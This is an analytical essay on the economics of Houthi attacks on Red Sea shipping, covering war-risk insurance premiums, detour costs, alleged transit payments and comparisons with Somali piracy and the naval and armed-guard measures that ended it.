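| Month | Passages through the strait (Lloyd's List) | Houthi-related incidents (JMIC) | Incidents per 100 passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2023 | 2,088 | 19 | 0.9 |
| January 2024 | 1,299 | 11 | 0.8 |
| May 2024 | 978 | 4 | 0.4 |
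| June 2024 | 927 | 17 | 1.8 |

In December 2023 there was about one incident for every 110 passages. The number of passages fell by 38% the next month.

The share of ships hit was smaller. If traffic averaged 950 passages a month in the other five months, ships passed through the strait about 10,000 times between December 2023 and August 2024. The Houthis damaged 43 ships, or about one for every 230 passages (0.4%). This is a rough estimate, because some of the attacked ships were in the Gulf of Aden and may not have used the strait. The traffic figures may also miss ships that had turned off their transponders, in which case the true share was even lower.

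On financial cost alone, an average risk of 0.4% does not seem enough to justify a detour. If a successful attack cost $50 million, the expected loss would be about $200,000 a voyage, far less than the $1 million cost of the detour in the earlier example. Even that estimate is too high, since most of the damaged ships suffered only minor damage. But the risk varied by ship. One bound for Israel was in much greater danger than one with no ties to the banned countries, and owners could not be sure how the Houthis would classify their ships. Owners also had to consider the crew, who could die in an attack whose financial cost the company could afford.

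### Mistakes and exemptions

The Houthis also attacked ships that their own rules seemed to let pass. The UN panel concluded in 2024 that they were attacking shipping indiscriminately, despite their claim to be targeting Israeli-linked ships. Some of these attacks were probably due to outdated information. JMIC sorts the ships on its list by their links to Israel, Britain or the United States, with separate categories for ships with no direct link and those with an "outdated association". A database may still list a ship's former owner after the ship is sold, and the new owner may not find out until the ship is attacked.

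The Houthis could attack many ships by mistake and still give owners a reason to obey their rules, as long as banned ships were in much more danger than permitted ones. Suppose 1,000 ships pass in a month, the rules ban 50 of them, and the Houthis attack five. Even if three of those five attacks are mistakes, a banned ship has a 4% chance of being attacked (2 in 50) and a permitted ship only about 0.3% (3 in 950). The banned ship is about 13 times as likely to be attacked, so an owner can greatly reduce the danger, though not to zero, by staying out of the banned group.

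The European Union's naval mission in the Red Sea, EUNAVFOR Aspides, opposed the Houthis but had to take their rules into account to give shipowners useful advice. In June 2026 it rated the threat as high for ships with Israeli or American links and low for all others. Its *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry* (2026) also describes announcements of transit bans as a sign of coming attacks.

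The HOCC's email of January 2025 does not mention China or Russia, which are often thought to have had special treatment. Neither country needed a written exemption, because the Houthis banned only certain classes of ship, and an ordinary Chinese or Russian ship with no link to the banned countries was already free to pass. A private promise to Beijing or Moscow would have mattered only if it covered ships in a banned class, such as a Chinese ship bound for Haifa, or if it made the Houthis check a ship's identity more carefully before firing.

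Chinese-owned or Chinese-flagged ships made 27% of all passages in July 2025, according to Lloyd's List (2025). This might mean that Chinese owners felt safer than others, but it is weak evidence of a special deal, because China has a very large merchant fleet. Ships with Greek links made 18%, even though the Houthis sank two Greek-operated ships that month. China also did not publicly accept a system that let only some ships through, and its representative at the Security Council urged the Houthis to respect the navigation rights of commercial ships from all countries.

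### Did shipping companies pay for safe passage?

In its 2024 report, the UN panel said unnamed sources had alleged that "a few shipping agencies" paid the Houthis to let ships through without an attack. According to these sources, the agencies dealt with a company connected to a senior Houthi leader, and the money moved through false trade transactions and hawala, an informal system in which brokers settle payments without using banks. The sources estimated that the Houthis earned about $180 million a month from these payments. The panel said it could not independently verify any of this.

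Some of the coverage left out these doubts. TradeWinds, a shipping news site, reported as fact that the Houthis were "shaking down shipowners" for $180 million a month. The Maritime Executive attributed the claim to local shipbrokers, although the panel mentions only "sources". DW, the German broadcaster, kept the word "allegedly" but multiplied the monthly figure to about $2.2 billion a year, which makes a guess by anonymous sources look like a total from yearly financial records.

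The sum is hard to reconcile with the traffic. Only 927 cargo ships passed through the strait in June 2024, so the Houthis would have needed about $190,000 from each ship. If only a tenth had paid, the average payment would have been about $1.9 million. Ships reportedly paid Iran a similar amount, $2 million, at Hormuz, but owners in the Red Sea could avoid paying by sending their ships round Africa.

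Most owners also had little reason to pay. The expected loss was at most about $200,000 for a ship at average risk, and less for a ship outside the banned classes. The owners with the most to gain from paying were those whose ships the Houthis had publicly sworn to attack, and selling them passage would have defeated the campaign's declared purpose.

The panel's 2025 report gives another reason for doubt. Its section on Houthi finances covers taxes, customs duties, telecoms, aviation fees and seized companies, but not transit fees, though it says in general terms that the Houthis were still using the methods described in the previous report. It puts telecoms revenue at about $92 million, which two weeks of the alleged fees would nearly have matched, so the fees should have been a main subject of the section. The Houthis were also sending text messages asking the public for 100 rials, about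 six US cents at the panel's exchange rate, to support their missile and drone forces. This might suggest they were short of money, but it proves little by itself because even rich governments raise money from patriotic citizens.

The Houthis told TradeWinds that the claims were "fabricated", but they would have said so even if the claims were true, because taking money from shipowners would have undermined their claim to be acting for the Palestinians. Companies that paid would have had just as much reason to keep quiet, especially if paying might breach sanctions. Several shipping sources told TradeWinds that companies had paid, which makes the story harder to dismiss entirely.

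Fees became an issue again in July 2026, when a Yemeni minister accused the Houthis of planning to charge ships, with Iranian experts helping to design the scheme (CNA's *Yemen government accuses Houthis of planning fees for Red Sea transit*, 2026). The HOCC denied this on 1 August and said that passage remained free (Reuters' *Yemen's Houthis deny plans to impose fees on ships*, 2026). It also told companies not to pay or give information to "unauthorized individuals or entities" (The Jerusalem Post's *Yemen's Houthis say no plans to tax vessels in Red Sea*). The HOCC probably issued this warning because it thought somebody might ask for money. Fraudsters could pretend to represent the Houthis, and a well-connected official could sell protection privately.

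Some companies or their agents therefore probably paid somebody. But the figure of $180 million a month is probably far too high, and there is no good evidence that fees were a major purpose of the campaign.

### Toll, tax or protection racket?

The Houthis' system for deciding who could pass was not much like a toll or a tax. A toll is a price for using a passage, like the one the Suez Canal charges. The Houthis did not publish a price, and under the official rules a banned ship could not buy its way through. A government taxes people or trade under its authority to pay for its general spending, as the Houthis do when they collect import duties at Hodeidah. They did not collect any declared payment from ships that were merely passing Yemen.

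A protection racket is a closer comparison. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly describes a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it, whereas a legitimate protector sells protection from a danger that mostly comes from others. Tilly argues that governments have often behaved like racketeers, since they tax their subjects for protection against wars that the governments themselves provoke.

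By this test, the Houthis met the main condition for a racket, because the danger they offered to spare ships from was their own missiles. Many of the Somali clan leaders who sheltered pirates had a better claim to be protectors, at least to the pirates, because they guarded captured ships against rival gangs. If the Houthis did sell safe passage, those sales fit Tilly's description exactly.

But the official system required owners to change their behaviour. An owner could avoid the ban by giving up Israeli ports, and sometimes by cutting ties with other companies that traded there. This resembles economic sanctions more than an ordinary racket, and the Houthis encouraged the comparison by using the terms "sanctions" and "due diligence". A government that imposes sanctions can usually threaten a company with fines or the loss of its bank accounts. The Houthis had no such power over foreign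 shipowners, so they threatened to sink their ships instead.

Tilly also borrowed the economic historian Frederic Lane's idea that merchants can profit from protection if they pay less for it than their competitors. Lane called this profit a protection rent. In the Red Sea, an owner whom the Houthis left alone could take the short route while rivals paid to sail round Africa. Because the detour had pushed up freight rates, that owner could charge more without bearing the extra cost. Some owners who kept using the strait may therefore have made more money during the campaign than before it, and had little commercial reason to want it to end.

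The Houthis already had most of what they needed to charge fees openly: a list of ships, an office whose emails shipowners read, and the weapons to punish those who refused. But if owners could pay to keep trading with Israel, the ban would put less pressure on Israel. The Houthis could have charged only the ships that weren't banned, but those ships had been passing for free, and a fee would have given their owners a new reason to go round Africa.

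## How insurance prices and detours spread the effect of attacks

Between December 2023 and August 2024, the Houthis damaged about one ship for every 230 that passed through the strait. The owners of the undamaged ships still paid higher insurance premiums because of the danger, and many other owners paid to send their ships around Africa instead. Somali pirates had raised the cost of shipping in a similar way, though by much less.

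### How war-risk cover works

A shipowner usually buys war cover for a year. The policy is valid worldwide except in listed areas, the waters that London's marine insurers name as high risk. The Swedish Club's *War Risk Insurance 2026* (2026) explains that an owner must report a voyage into a listed area before it starts, and that the insurer may then charge an additional premium. In the Red Sea this premium typically buys seven days of cover, and insurers review their rates every 24 hours.

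The Joint War Committee, whose members come from the Lloyd's of London market and other London insurance companies, draws up the list, according to Reuters' *London Insurers Widen Red Sea High-Risk Zone After Houthi Attacks* (2026). The committee does not set prices, and its *JWC Listed Areas* (2026) leaves each insurer and owner to negotiate how the list applies to their contract. But insurers pay close attention to the list. The committee widened the Red Sea area on 29 July 2026, and The Swedish Club adopted the new boundary two days later. Neil Roberts, the committee's secretary, told AFP in an interview published by TRENDS MENA that insurers can review both the ship and the voyage before setting a premium.

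An annual policy gives a shipowner little protection against a sudden change, because the insurer can cancel at short notice and offer new terms. The Swedish Club gave its members 13 days' notice. West P&I's *Notice of Cancellation and Reinstatement in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business* (2026) gave 72 hours, after the club's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) cancelled the club's own cover. A ship sailing from Asia to Europe can easily be at sea when such a notice takes effect.

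The Swedish Club also changed its rules so that an owner can claim a captured or trapped ship as a total loss only after it has been stuck for 12 months in a row. By the end of November, Somali pirates had held none of the ships they seized in 2026 for that long. An owner with this cover would therefore still have had a strong reason to pay a ransom. Some owners carry separate kidnap insurance for ransoms.

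### From a few attacks to a price for every ship

To cover its claims, an insurer has to charge a percentage of each ship's value equal to the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the share of the value that an attack would destroy. By August 2024, the Houthis had seriously damaged six ships and slightly damaged 37, in roughly 10,000 passages. If serious damage cost the whole value of a ship and minor damage cost 5% of it, the insurer would have needed a premium of about 0.08%, or $63,000 for a ship worth $80 million.

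Insurers have charged far more than 0.08%, even when the Houthis were not attacking ships. After the Houthis fired missiles at Israel in March 2026, the Red Sea premium rose from about 0.6% to between 0.65% and 0.75%, according to a broker cited in Argus' *Red Sea AWRP up after Houthi attack on Israel* (2026). An owner who made no claim might get a quarter to a half of the premium back. Even with the largest refund, the owner would have paid about four times the 0.08%.

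Part of the difference is the insurer's profit, but an insurer also has good reasons not to rely on past averages. Most of the ships in greatest danger had left the Red Sea, so the attack rate among those that stayed understated the danger to the rest. The Houthis could also change their rules overnight and hit several ships in a week, and the insurer needs enough money to pay those claims at once.

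In July 2026 the usual insurance quote for the southern Red Sea rose from 0.3% to over 1% of a ship's value in about a week, after the Houthis announced a blockade of Saudi Arabia and said they had attacked two tankers. For an $80 million ship, that is an increase of at least $560,000. About 265 ships a week were passing through the strait. If every ship had been worth $80 million and insured at the quoted rates, owners would have paid an extra $148 million a week. The true figure was certainly lower, because many ships are worth less and owners negotiate discounts, but two attacks could still cost shipowners far more than the damage they did.

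### When the detour becomes cheaper

The owner of an $80 million ship pays $240,000 at a premium of 0.3%, $800,000 at 1% and $2.4 million at 3%. Suppose going round Africa costs $1 million after subtracting the canal toll the owner saves. If the premium were the owner's only concern, they would divert the ship once the premium passed 1.25%.

The premium is rarely the only concern. A security firm's team of four guards cost about $3,000 a day when economists asked around 2012, so ten days would add $30,000. The crew may want extra pay, and the owner may be willing to spend something to keep them out of danger. Let *W* be the ship's value, *r* the premium, *S* these other costs and *D* the net cost of the detour. The owner should divert when

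*rW* + *S* > *D*

If *S* is $400,000, the owner diverts at a premium of only 0.75%. A refund has the opposite effect: if the insurer returns half the premium and there are no other costs, the owner could accept a quote of up to 2.5%. An owner who refuses to risk the crew will divert no matter what the insurer charges.

The ship's value also matters. If the detour still cost $1 million, it would be cheaper than paying any premium above 5% for an old bulk carrier worth $20 million, or above 0.625% for a new container ship worth $160 million. A large ship also burns more fuel on the longer route, which narrows the gap. But the remaining difference may be one reason cheap, old ships tend to stay in dangerous waters after expensive ones have left.

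#### The limit on what the holder can charge

The most a shipowner would pay for safe passage is the cost of the detour minus the insurance premium and other costs. For the $80 million ship, a premium of 0.3% and other costs of $400,000 would leave at most $360,000 for the fee. A premium of 0.75% would leave nothing.

An armed group that wants to collect fees therefore has to make shipowners fear attack without alarming the insurers of ships that pay. Each attack makes the threat more believable, but it may also raise the premium, which comes out of the same $1 million as the fee. The group would do best if insurers believed that paying ships were almost perfectly safe.

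The owner also pays Egypt's canal toll. In November 2026 the canal earned about $500,000 per ship. If the toll for the $80 million ship were that much and Egypt waived it, the detour would cost a net $1.5 million instead of $1 million, and the owner could accept a premium of up to 1.875%. Egypt could therefore keep some ships on the route by charging less, but a group selling safe passage could then raise its own fee by the same amount.

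The limit also rises when many ships divert. They spend longer at sea, so fewer ships are available and the cost of hiring one goes up. By September 2026, hiring an oil tanker cost at least $500,000 a day, according to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Insurance Triples Amidst Global Shipping Tensions* (2026). At that rate, ten extra days cost $5 million before fuel and tolls, so a tanker worth $100 million would break even at a premium of around 5% of its value.

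A similar limit applies to political demands. A government whose trade can take another route for $1 million a ship has little reason to make a concession that would cost it more than all the detours combined. Egypt is different because it loses Suez Canal tolls when ships divert and can't avoid that loss by rerouting them.

### What Somali piracy cost shippers

Somali pirates never raised costs enough to make many ships divert. In *The welfare cost of lawlessness*, Besley, Fetzer and Mueller (2015) estimated from the prices companies paid to charter ships that piracy raised shipping costs by 8% to 12%. The pirates made about $120 million and caused more than $630 million in waste.

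An earlier version, Besley, Fetzer and Mueller (2012), sets out the method in detail. The researchers matched about 24,000 charters of dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as grain and iron ore, with monthly records of pirate attacks. The charter records ran from November 2002 to December 2010 and included each ship's size, its daily hire rate, and where the voyage began and ended. The researchers used a computer program to find the shortest sea route for each voyage, and counted the charter as exposed to piracy if that route crossed the waters off Somalia. About a quarter of the ships went through the Gulf of Aden, according to Fetzer's summary of *The Welfare Cost of Lawlessness*.

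#### Before and after May 2008

In May 2008 the Joint War Committee listed the Gulf of Aden as a war-risk area. Pirate attacks rose from an average of 2.8 a month before then to 17.1 a month afterwards. Ships on exposed routes had cost about the same to hire as ships on other routes, but after May 2008 they cost about 15% more. A worldwide change, such as the financial crisis later that year, cannot easily explain this difference, because it would have affected the other routes too.

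The 15% is a simple difference between averages. Besley and colleagues then adjusted for each ship's size, its route and the month of the charter. After this adjustment, each additional attack in a month raised the hire rate by a little under 0.6%, so 14 more attacks raised it by about 8%. When they used the date of the insurers' listing instead of the number of attacks, the increase was about 12%.

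The weather provides a good check on whether shipping costs rose in 2008 because of piracy or because of some unrelated change in trade between Asia and Europe. Pirates cannot easily use small skiffs in monsoon winds, and after May 2008 the extra cost of the Somali routes was roughly twice as high when the winds suited them. Chartering a ship through the Gulf of Aden was about 14% cheaper in July and August than in March and April, according to the International Growth Centre, which helped fund the research. This seasonal pattern did not exist before piracy surged.

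#### No significant rerouting

Besley and colleagues found no clear evidence that piracy diverted cargo from the Suez Canal. Cargo through the canal fell by about 30% as attacks increased, but the fall came about two months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, when world trade was collapsing. Once they allowed for a break in November 2008, their estimate of the effect of piracy shrank to about 1% and was no longer statistically significant, though their data could not rule out a fall of up to 3.5%. They also found no significant change in the average size of ships on the exposed routes.

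Owners kept using the route because piracy cost them less than a detour. It added around $94,000 to a voyage by a Panamax, a ship built to fit the old locks of the Panama Canal, which is less than a tenth of the $1 million detour in the example above.

#### The waste compared with a tax

To estimate the total cost, Besley and colleagues started with the 646 million tons of shipping that passed through the Gulf of Aden in 2010. The average voyage took 30.3 days at a daily rate of about 47 cents a ton, so an 8.2% increase cost $758 million. They subtracted the $120 million that the pirates kept, because that money went to someone instead of being wasted, and arrived at $638 million.

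They then estimated that a 0.8% tax on charters through the wider Somali area would have given the pirates the same income. Piracy raised shipping costs by 8% to 12%, or 10 to 15 times as much. Most of what shippers paid went on guards, insurance, damage and long negotiations rather than to the pirates.

Besley and colleagues explain this with the economist Mancur Olson's distinction between roving bandits, who take what they can and move on, and stationary bandits, who control a territory and can take a regular share, as a state does with taxes. Stationary banditry wastes much less. The pirates were roving bandits at sea, even though they needed a settled base on land. A group that held a strait and collected a predictable fee would be closer to a stationary bandit, and shippers might lose less to it than they lost to the pirates.

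The estimate of waste is uncertain because Besley and colleagues applied the increase to every kind of cargo, although the charters were all for dry bulk ships. If piracy had not raised the cost of container shipping at all, the waste would have been only about $208 million. Container ships probably did face some extra cost, so the true figure is likely between $208 million and the original estimate.

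However, they seem to have overestimated the pirates' income. They assumed ransoms of about $200 million in 2010, which left $120 million after expenses. The World Bank study's figures for that year imply only about $88 million. If that figure is right, piracy was an even more wasteful way of moving money to Somalia.

Even the widest estimate in the 2012 version, $3.3 billion, is far below the World Bank's $18 billion a year. Besley and colleagues inferred their figure from what charterers paid, which makes it more convincing as a measure of shipping costs. It leaves out most of the cost of naval patrols, but including that cost would not close the gap. Besley and colleagues put the European Union's mission at about $340 million a year.

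### The Red Sea after 2023

The Houthis had a much greater effect on traffic. In 2023, container ships with a combined capacity of about 1.29 million TEU (20-foot container equivalents) passed through the Suez Canal in an average week. By the last week of the year, weekly capacity had dropped to 330,000 TEU. From February 2024 to mid-2026 it averaged 141,000, or 11% of the 2023 level, according to MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026), which uses figures from the shipping association BIMCO.

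Other kinds of ship were less likely to leave. Ships made 1,128 passages through the Bab el-Mandeb in November 2025, the most in any month since January 2024. That was still less than half the number before the Houthis seized the *Galaxy Leader*, according to Lloyd's List's *Bab el Mandeb transits hit highest level in nearly two years*.

Container lines had several reasons to take the detour. Their ships are valuable, and a line that trades with Israel could make its whole fleet a target for the Houthis. Container lines also run to a timetable, and a detour that always takes ten days is easier to plan for than a strait that might close without warning.

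#### Freight rates and emissions

Long detours also require more ships. A weekly service with a round trip of 70 days needs ten ships. If the detour adds ten days each way, the round trip takes 90 days and the service needs 13 ships to carry the same amount of cargo. This keeps freight rates up, because fewer ships are left for other routes. When shipping lines return to Suez, they free those ships. An analyst told gCaptain that freight rates could fall by up to 25% worldwide in 2026 even if nothing changed in the Red Sea, and advised shippers to prepare for disruption if the lines returned in large numbers.

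The extra sailing also produces more carbon dioxide. A large container ship that burns 100 tonnes of fuel oil a day would emit about 3,100 tonnes more over a ten-day detour. Most of the people harmed by those emissions have no part in the voyage, so the owner has little reason to consider that harm when choosing a route.

#### Egypt's losses and the recovery of 2026

Egypt's prime minister puts the lost canal revenue at more than $6 billion a year, according to *Suez Canal Revenue Still Far Below Peak, Egypt Says* (Ncube, 2026). This matches the fall in revenue between 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, the canal's revenue was still less than half its peak.

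The canal has since been recovering quickly. In November 2026 it earned $780 million from 1,550 ships, compared with $380 million from 1,160 ships a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Suez Canal revenues surge 105 pct to 780 mln USD in Nov* (2026). The average ship was almost 50% larger, which suggests big container ships were coming back. Revenue that month was only about 9% below the monthly average for 2023.

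This happened while the Houthis were at war with Saudi Arabia and held the Yemeni side of the strait. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, two large container lines that run a joint network, announced on 6 July that one of their services would return to the Suez Canal. The blockade two weeks later did not reverse the trend. By mid-October, shipping lines had announced changes to 16 services, and container capacity through the canal had passed half its 2023 level. gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026) reported that the lines were speeding up their return while the Houthis advanced along the coast.

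In 2024 the Houthis cost Egypt most of its income from the Suez Canal. In 2026 their threats brought Egypt some business, because tankers carrying Saudi oil turned north to avoid the Bab el-Mandeb and paid to leave through the canal. Bloomberg's *Suez Canal Revival Gathers Pace as Hormuz Crisis Reroutes Ships* (2026) reported that canal revenue in July was 42% higher than a year earlier, and attributed the increase to both the closure of Hormuz and the Houthis' threats.

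### Premiums in 2026

After the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, premiums fell to their lowest since November 2023, according to S&P Global. Freight News' *Houthi pause signals slow Red Sea transit resumption* reported that they fell for ships with American or British links, but not by much for Israeli-owned ships. Insurers were evidently already pricing ships according to the Houthis' rules.

The Houthis' announcement of a blockade of Saudi Arabia on 20 July 2026 raised insurance premiums the same day (Maritime Logistics Professional, *Red Sea Shipping Insurance Rises After Houthis Announce Blockade*, 2026). On 21 July, three tankers loaded with Saudi oil turned back after the Houthis emailed a warning to shipping companies (Tan and Verma, *Three Tankers Carrying Saudi Crude Make U-Turns in Red Sea*, 2026). The usual quote that day was about 0.75% of a ship's value, or $750,000 for a $100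 million tanker. The detour through Suez and around Africa to two of the ships' likely customers, in China and India, would have cost far more, so the owners were probably avoiding the danger rather than the premium.

The 23 July insurance quotes below come from MarineLink's *Shipping Insurance Costs for Red Sea Voyages Surge After Houthi Attacks* (2026), and the 24 September quotes come from its later report on tanker insurance. Both are Reuters reports based on unnamed industry sources. The market does not publish the rates owners finally agree to, which may be lower.

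| Date in 2026 | Ships | Quoted premium | Cost for an $80 million ship |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mid-July | Southern Red Sea voyages | 0.3% | $240,000 |
| 21 July | Southern Red Sea voyages | 0.75% | $600,000 |
| 23 July | Southern Red Sea voyages | Over 1% | Over $800,000 |
| 23 July | Ships calling at southern Saudi ports | Up to 3% | Up to $2.4 million |
| 23 July | Ships calling at Jeddah or Yanbu | About 0.1% | $80,000 |
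| 24 September | Tankers with no Saudi link | 0.2–0.3% | $160,000–$240,000 |
| 24 September | Saudi-linked tankers calling at Yanbu | About 3% | $2.4 million |
| 24 September | Ships calling at Saudi ports south of Yanbu | Up to 7% | Up to $5.6 million |

On 29 July the Joint War Committee moved the northern boundary of the listed area from 18°N to 25.5°N, excluding Egyptian territorial waters. The move of about 800 kilometres, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Red Sea Brief* (2026), brought Jeddah and Yanbu into the area. Along the Saudi coast, only ships that called at a port had needed extra cover, but now ships that sailed past needed it too, as NNPC Marine Insurance's *Joint War Committee amends Listed Areas including Saudi Arabia* explains.

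By late September, insuring a tanker with no Saudi link cost no more than before the blockade, even though the Houthis had just captured the Yemeni side of the strait. Insuring a tanker calling at Yanbu cost at least ten times as much. Insurers were therefore counting on the Houthis to keep their promise to attack only Saudi-linked ships. Insurers lose money when they misjudge such risks, so their quotes are better evidence that the Houthis were believed than anything the group said about itself.

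The gap in insurance premiums gave traders a reason to hide a cargo's origin. For a tanker worth $100 million, a 3% premium costs $2.7 million more than a 0.3% premium. In September traders were preparing to move Saudi oil to Port Said, on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, and pump it into other tankers there. Those tankers could then sail south through the Bab el-Mandeb without having called at a Saudi port.

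### Do insurers magnify the danger?

Some people in shipping argue that insurers can restrict traffic more than the attackers do. Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* suggested in 2026 that the biggest constraint on shipping in the Persian Gulf might be insurers' willingness to provide cover, rather than the attacks. gCaptain describes high insurance costs as a major reason many lines delayed their return to Suez.

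The best evidence for this view from the Red Sea comes from August 2026. *War risk insurers withdraw cover for Red Sea insurance following deadly incident* (Lin, 2026) reports that, after the first deadly attack since the blockade, five of the world's largest P&I clubs withdrew part of their war cover for the area on the same day. The clubs were renegotiating with their own reinsurers. When many insurers depend on the same few reinsurers, a single attack can leave many ships without cover at once, including ships the Houthis have no interest in attacking.

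The clubs soon let owners buy back the missing cover. Lloyd's List Intelligence reported on 20 August that this had helped prevent the sharp price rises of earlier crises. Insurers were pricing voyages case by case, though charterers could not buy the replacement cover for Saudi-owned, Saudi-operated or Saudi-flagged ships. Traffic fell by only about 10%, from an average of 296 passages a week in the six months before the blockade to 265 in its first three weeks.

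The committee's decision to extend the listed area so far north also looks reasonable in hindsight. It acted after attacks on two Saudi-linked ships, one of them near the Yemeni border, when insurers were quoting only about 0.1% for Yanbu. On 24 August a projectile hit a Saudi supertanker off Yanbu, according to another Lloyd's List Intelligence briefing. Insurers have also paid for real losses. LaRocco (2026), in *War Risk Claims Top $2 Billion as Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz*, described the payout for ships damaged in the Iran war as the second largest for marine insurers in more than a decade.

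The Somali evidence only partly supports the idea that prices follow danger. The extra cost of shipping rose and fell with the pirates' season, but it did not disappear in July and August, when there were hardly more attacks than before 2008. Owners still had to buy war cover in those months because the Gulf of Aden was on the insurers' list of high-risk areas all year.

Insurance can also reduce an attacker's leverage. An owner with a single ship might refuse even a tiny chance of losing all $80 million, but may be willing to pay $240,000 for cover. Without insurers, the Houthis could probably have driven ships out of the Red Sea with fewer attacks. On balance, insurers mostly assessed the danger and charged heavily to take it on. They magnified the effect of attacks mainly when they withdrew cover together, and in August 2026 that did not last long.

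A government can also take over part of the cost. In September Saudi Arabia appointed the Saudi Reinsurance Company to lead a national pool for marine war insurance. If the pool charges less than London insurers, more shipowners may be willing to call at Saudi ports. But Saudi Arabia would then pay for losses from the attacks itself, and cheaper insurance would not protect the crews.

### Who gained from the disruption

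Lloyd's List Intelligence reported that owners of crude oil tankers were benefiting in 2026. Saudi oil shipped north often had to move in several steps, because a fully loaded supertanker sits too deep in the water for the Suez Canal. Some tankers unloaded part of their cargo at Ain Sukhna, at the southern end of the canal, sailed through, and took on more oil from a pipeline on the Mediterranean coast. These extra steps kept tankers busy or waiting. The average price of an old tanker rose above $100 million as Gulf producers hurried to buy tankers of their own.

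Higher ship prices also make war insurance more expensive, because insurers charge a percentage of the ship's value. If a tanker's value goes from $50 million to $100 million, a 3% premium rises from $1.5 million to $3 million even though the danger is the same.

Container lines could also gain from the longer route, as long as customers paid enough to cover the extra fuel and ships. But they did not need the disruption to make money. By November 2026, Hapag-Lloyd's profit was rising sharply on higher freight rates even as it moved services back to the Red Sea, according to a report listed by Strategic Energy Map's *Suez Canal* (2026). The canal was by then carrying 36% of the container capacity that went by either Suez or the Cape, up from an average of 8% between 2024 and mid-2026 but well below the level of about 80% before the attacks.

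## What navies, guards and air strikes achieved

Insurance spread the cost of attacks among shipowners but did nothing to prevent them. Governments began sending warships to the waters off Somalia in 2008, and by mid-2012 pirates had almost stopped capturing ships. From late 2023 some of the same navies fought the Houthis with far more firepower, but most container ships stayed out of the Red Sea for over two years.

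### Patrols and the guarded corridor

The European Union launched its naval mission against piracy, Operation Atalanta, in December 2008. NATO ran a second mission, Ocean Shield, and an American-led coalition ran a third. China and Russia sent warships of their own.

The navies created a guarded route through the Gulf of Aden, the Internationally Recommended Transit Corridor, about 490 nautical miles long. Merchant ships sailed along it in groups while warships patrolled nearby. Pirates may need only about 15 minutes to board a ship after its crew spots them, so a warship helps only if its helicopter can arrive sooner. A helicopter flying at 120 knots covers 30 nautical miles in that time, so about nine warships spaced along the corridor could protect every ship in it.

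The pirates moved from the corridor to the open sea, as far as 1,000 nautical miles from the Somali coast. A half-circle with that radius covers almost 1.6 million square nautical miles, and protecting all of it to the same standard would take more than 500 warships. Shortland and Vothknecht (2010), in *Combating "Maritime Terrorism" off the Coast of Somalia*, called the patrols of 2008 to 2010 a qualified success. Attacks stopped rising but stayed high, and the patrols also seemed to deter pirates from allying with Islamist groups.

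Sorenson and Widen (2014), in *Irregular Warfare and Tactical Changes*, found that pirates adapted their tactics to the circumstances, while navies became better at capturing them and merchant ships became better at avoiding them. Pirates moved some hostages, often including the captain, from the ships to houses ashore. A navy that stormed the ship would then have endangered those hostages.

In July 2011 the commander of the EU force, Major General Buster Howes, said that years of patrols had "failed to strategically deter piracy". *Robin Hook* (Shortland 2011) quotes him and describes wide agreement among academics and naval officers that only a solution on land would work. Hijackings collapsed within a year, even though there had been no solution on land.

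On 15 May 2012, the EU force's aircraft destroyed equipment that pirates had gathered on the shore for an expedition, according to OCCRP's *Behind the Demise of Somali Pirates*. Hijackings were already falling, so the raid cannot have started the decline, but it may have discouraged financiers from paying for more boats.

### Razor wire and armed guards

About 15 shipping and government organisations drew up "best management practices" for merchant ships. Crews were to sail through dangerous waters at full speed, remove ladders, and put razor wire or high-pressure hoses around the deck. These measures are cheap, but they help because a pirate has to climb the side of a moving ship from a small boat, and any delay gives the crew more time to reach the citadel.

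Shipping companies were slower to accept armed guards. Small Arms Survey (2012) reports that the industry had long resisted carrying weapons because of legal and insurance problems, danger to the crew and fear that pirates would become more violent. Several governments and the IMO gradually accepted guards as an option but did not encourage them.

The use of armed guards then spread quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fighting Maritime Piracy* estimates that private teams protected 40% of large commercial vessels in the region, and that a four-man team cost $45,000. Pirates had not captured any ship with armed guards aboard.

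Luck is a poor explanation for why none of the 31 ships that pirates captured in 2011 carried guards. If guards made no difference and only one ship in ten carried them, the chance that all 31 would be unguarded is 0.9³¹, or about 4%. If four ships in ten carried them, the chance is less than one in a million. The share of ships with guards that year was probably somewhere in between.

Other precautions may deserve some of the credit, since an owner who pays for guards probably also fits razor wire. But pirates did attack guarded ships and fail. Maritime Professional's *The Pirate Surge That Never Was* cites EU naval figures from November 2011 showing 11 attacks, five of them on ships with armed teams. Five in 11 is close to the estimated share of ships with guards, which suggests that pirates often could not tell which ships to avoid. If so, guards also helped unguarded ships, because pirates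 wasted fuel and time on targets they could not take.

### What ended the wave

In *Preventing Piracy off Somalia*, the criminologist Townsley summarises the most direct attempt to separate the effects of these measures. He and two colleagues used American records of attempted and successful attacks from 2006 to 2014. They looked for a change in the trend after navies began patrolling the corridor, after pirate courts opened and after ships adopted protection measures, allowing for monsoons and the amount of traffic.

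Patrols reduced attacks around the corridor but pushed them into waters the warships could not reach. Ship protection, including armed guards, had a large and lasting effect, and attacks fell to levels last seen before the surge. A likely reason for the difference is that guards and razor wire travel with the ship, so pirates cannot avoid them by moving to other waters.

Townsley found no effect from prosecutions. In January 2011 Jack Lang, the UN's adviser on piracy law, reported that navies released without trial more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught. Arrests also became harder as pirates moved to other waters, and few financiers went to sea. However, trials and prison sentences build up slowly, and Townsley's method, which looks for a change after a starting date, could easily miss a gradual effect.

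The Conversation's *Somali piracy, once an unsolvable security threat, has almost completely stopped* gives the courts more credit. It reports agreement among academics and practitioners that piracy fell because of a combination of naval operations, ship protection, laws for prosecuting pirates, and prisons in the region to hold them. It counts 212 attacks in 2011 and 10 in 2012, while the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Naval Interventions in Somali Piracy* counts 237 in 2011 and 12 in 2014. The two evidently define attacks differently, but both show a collapse.

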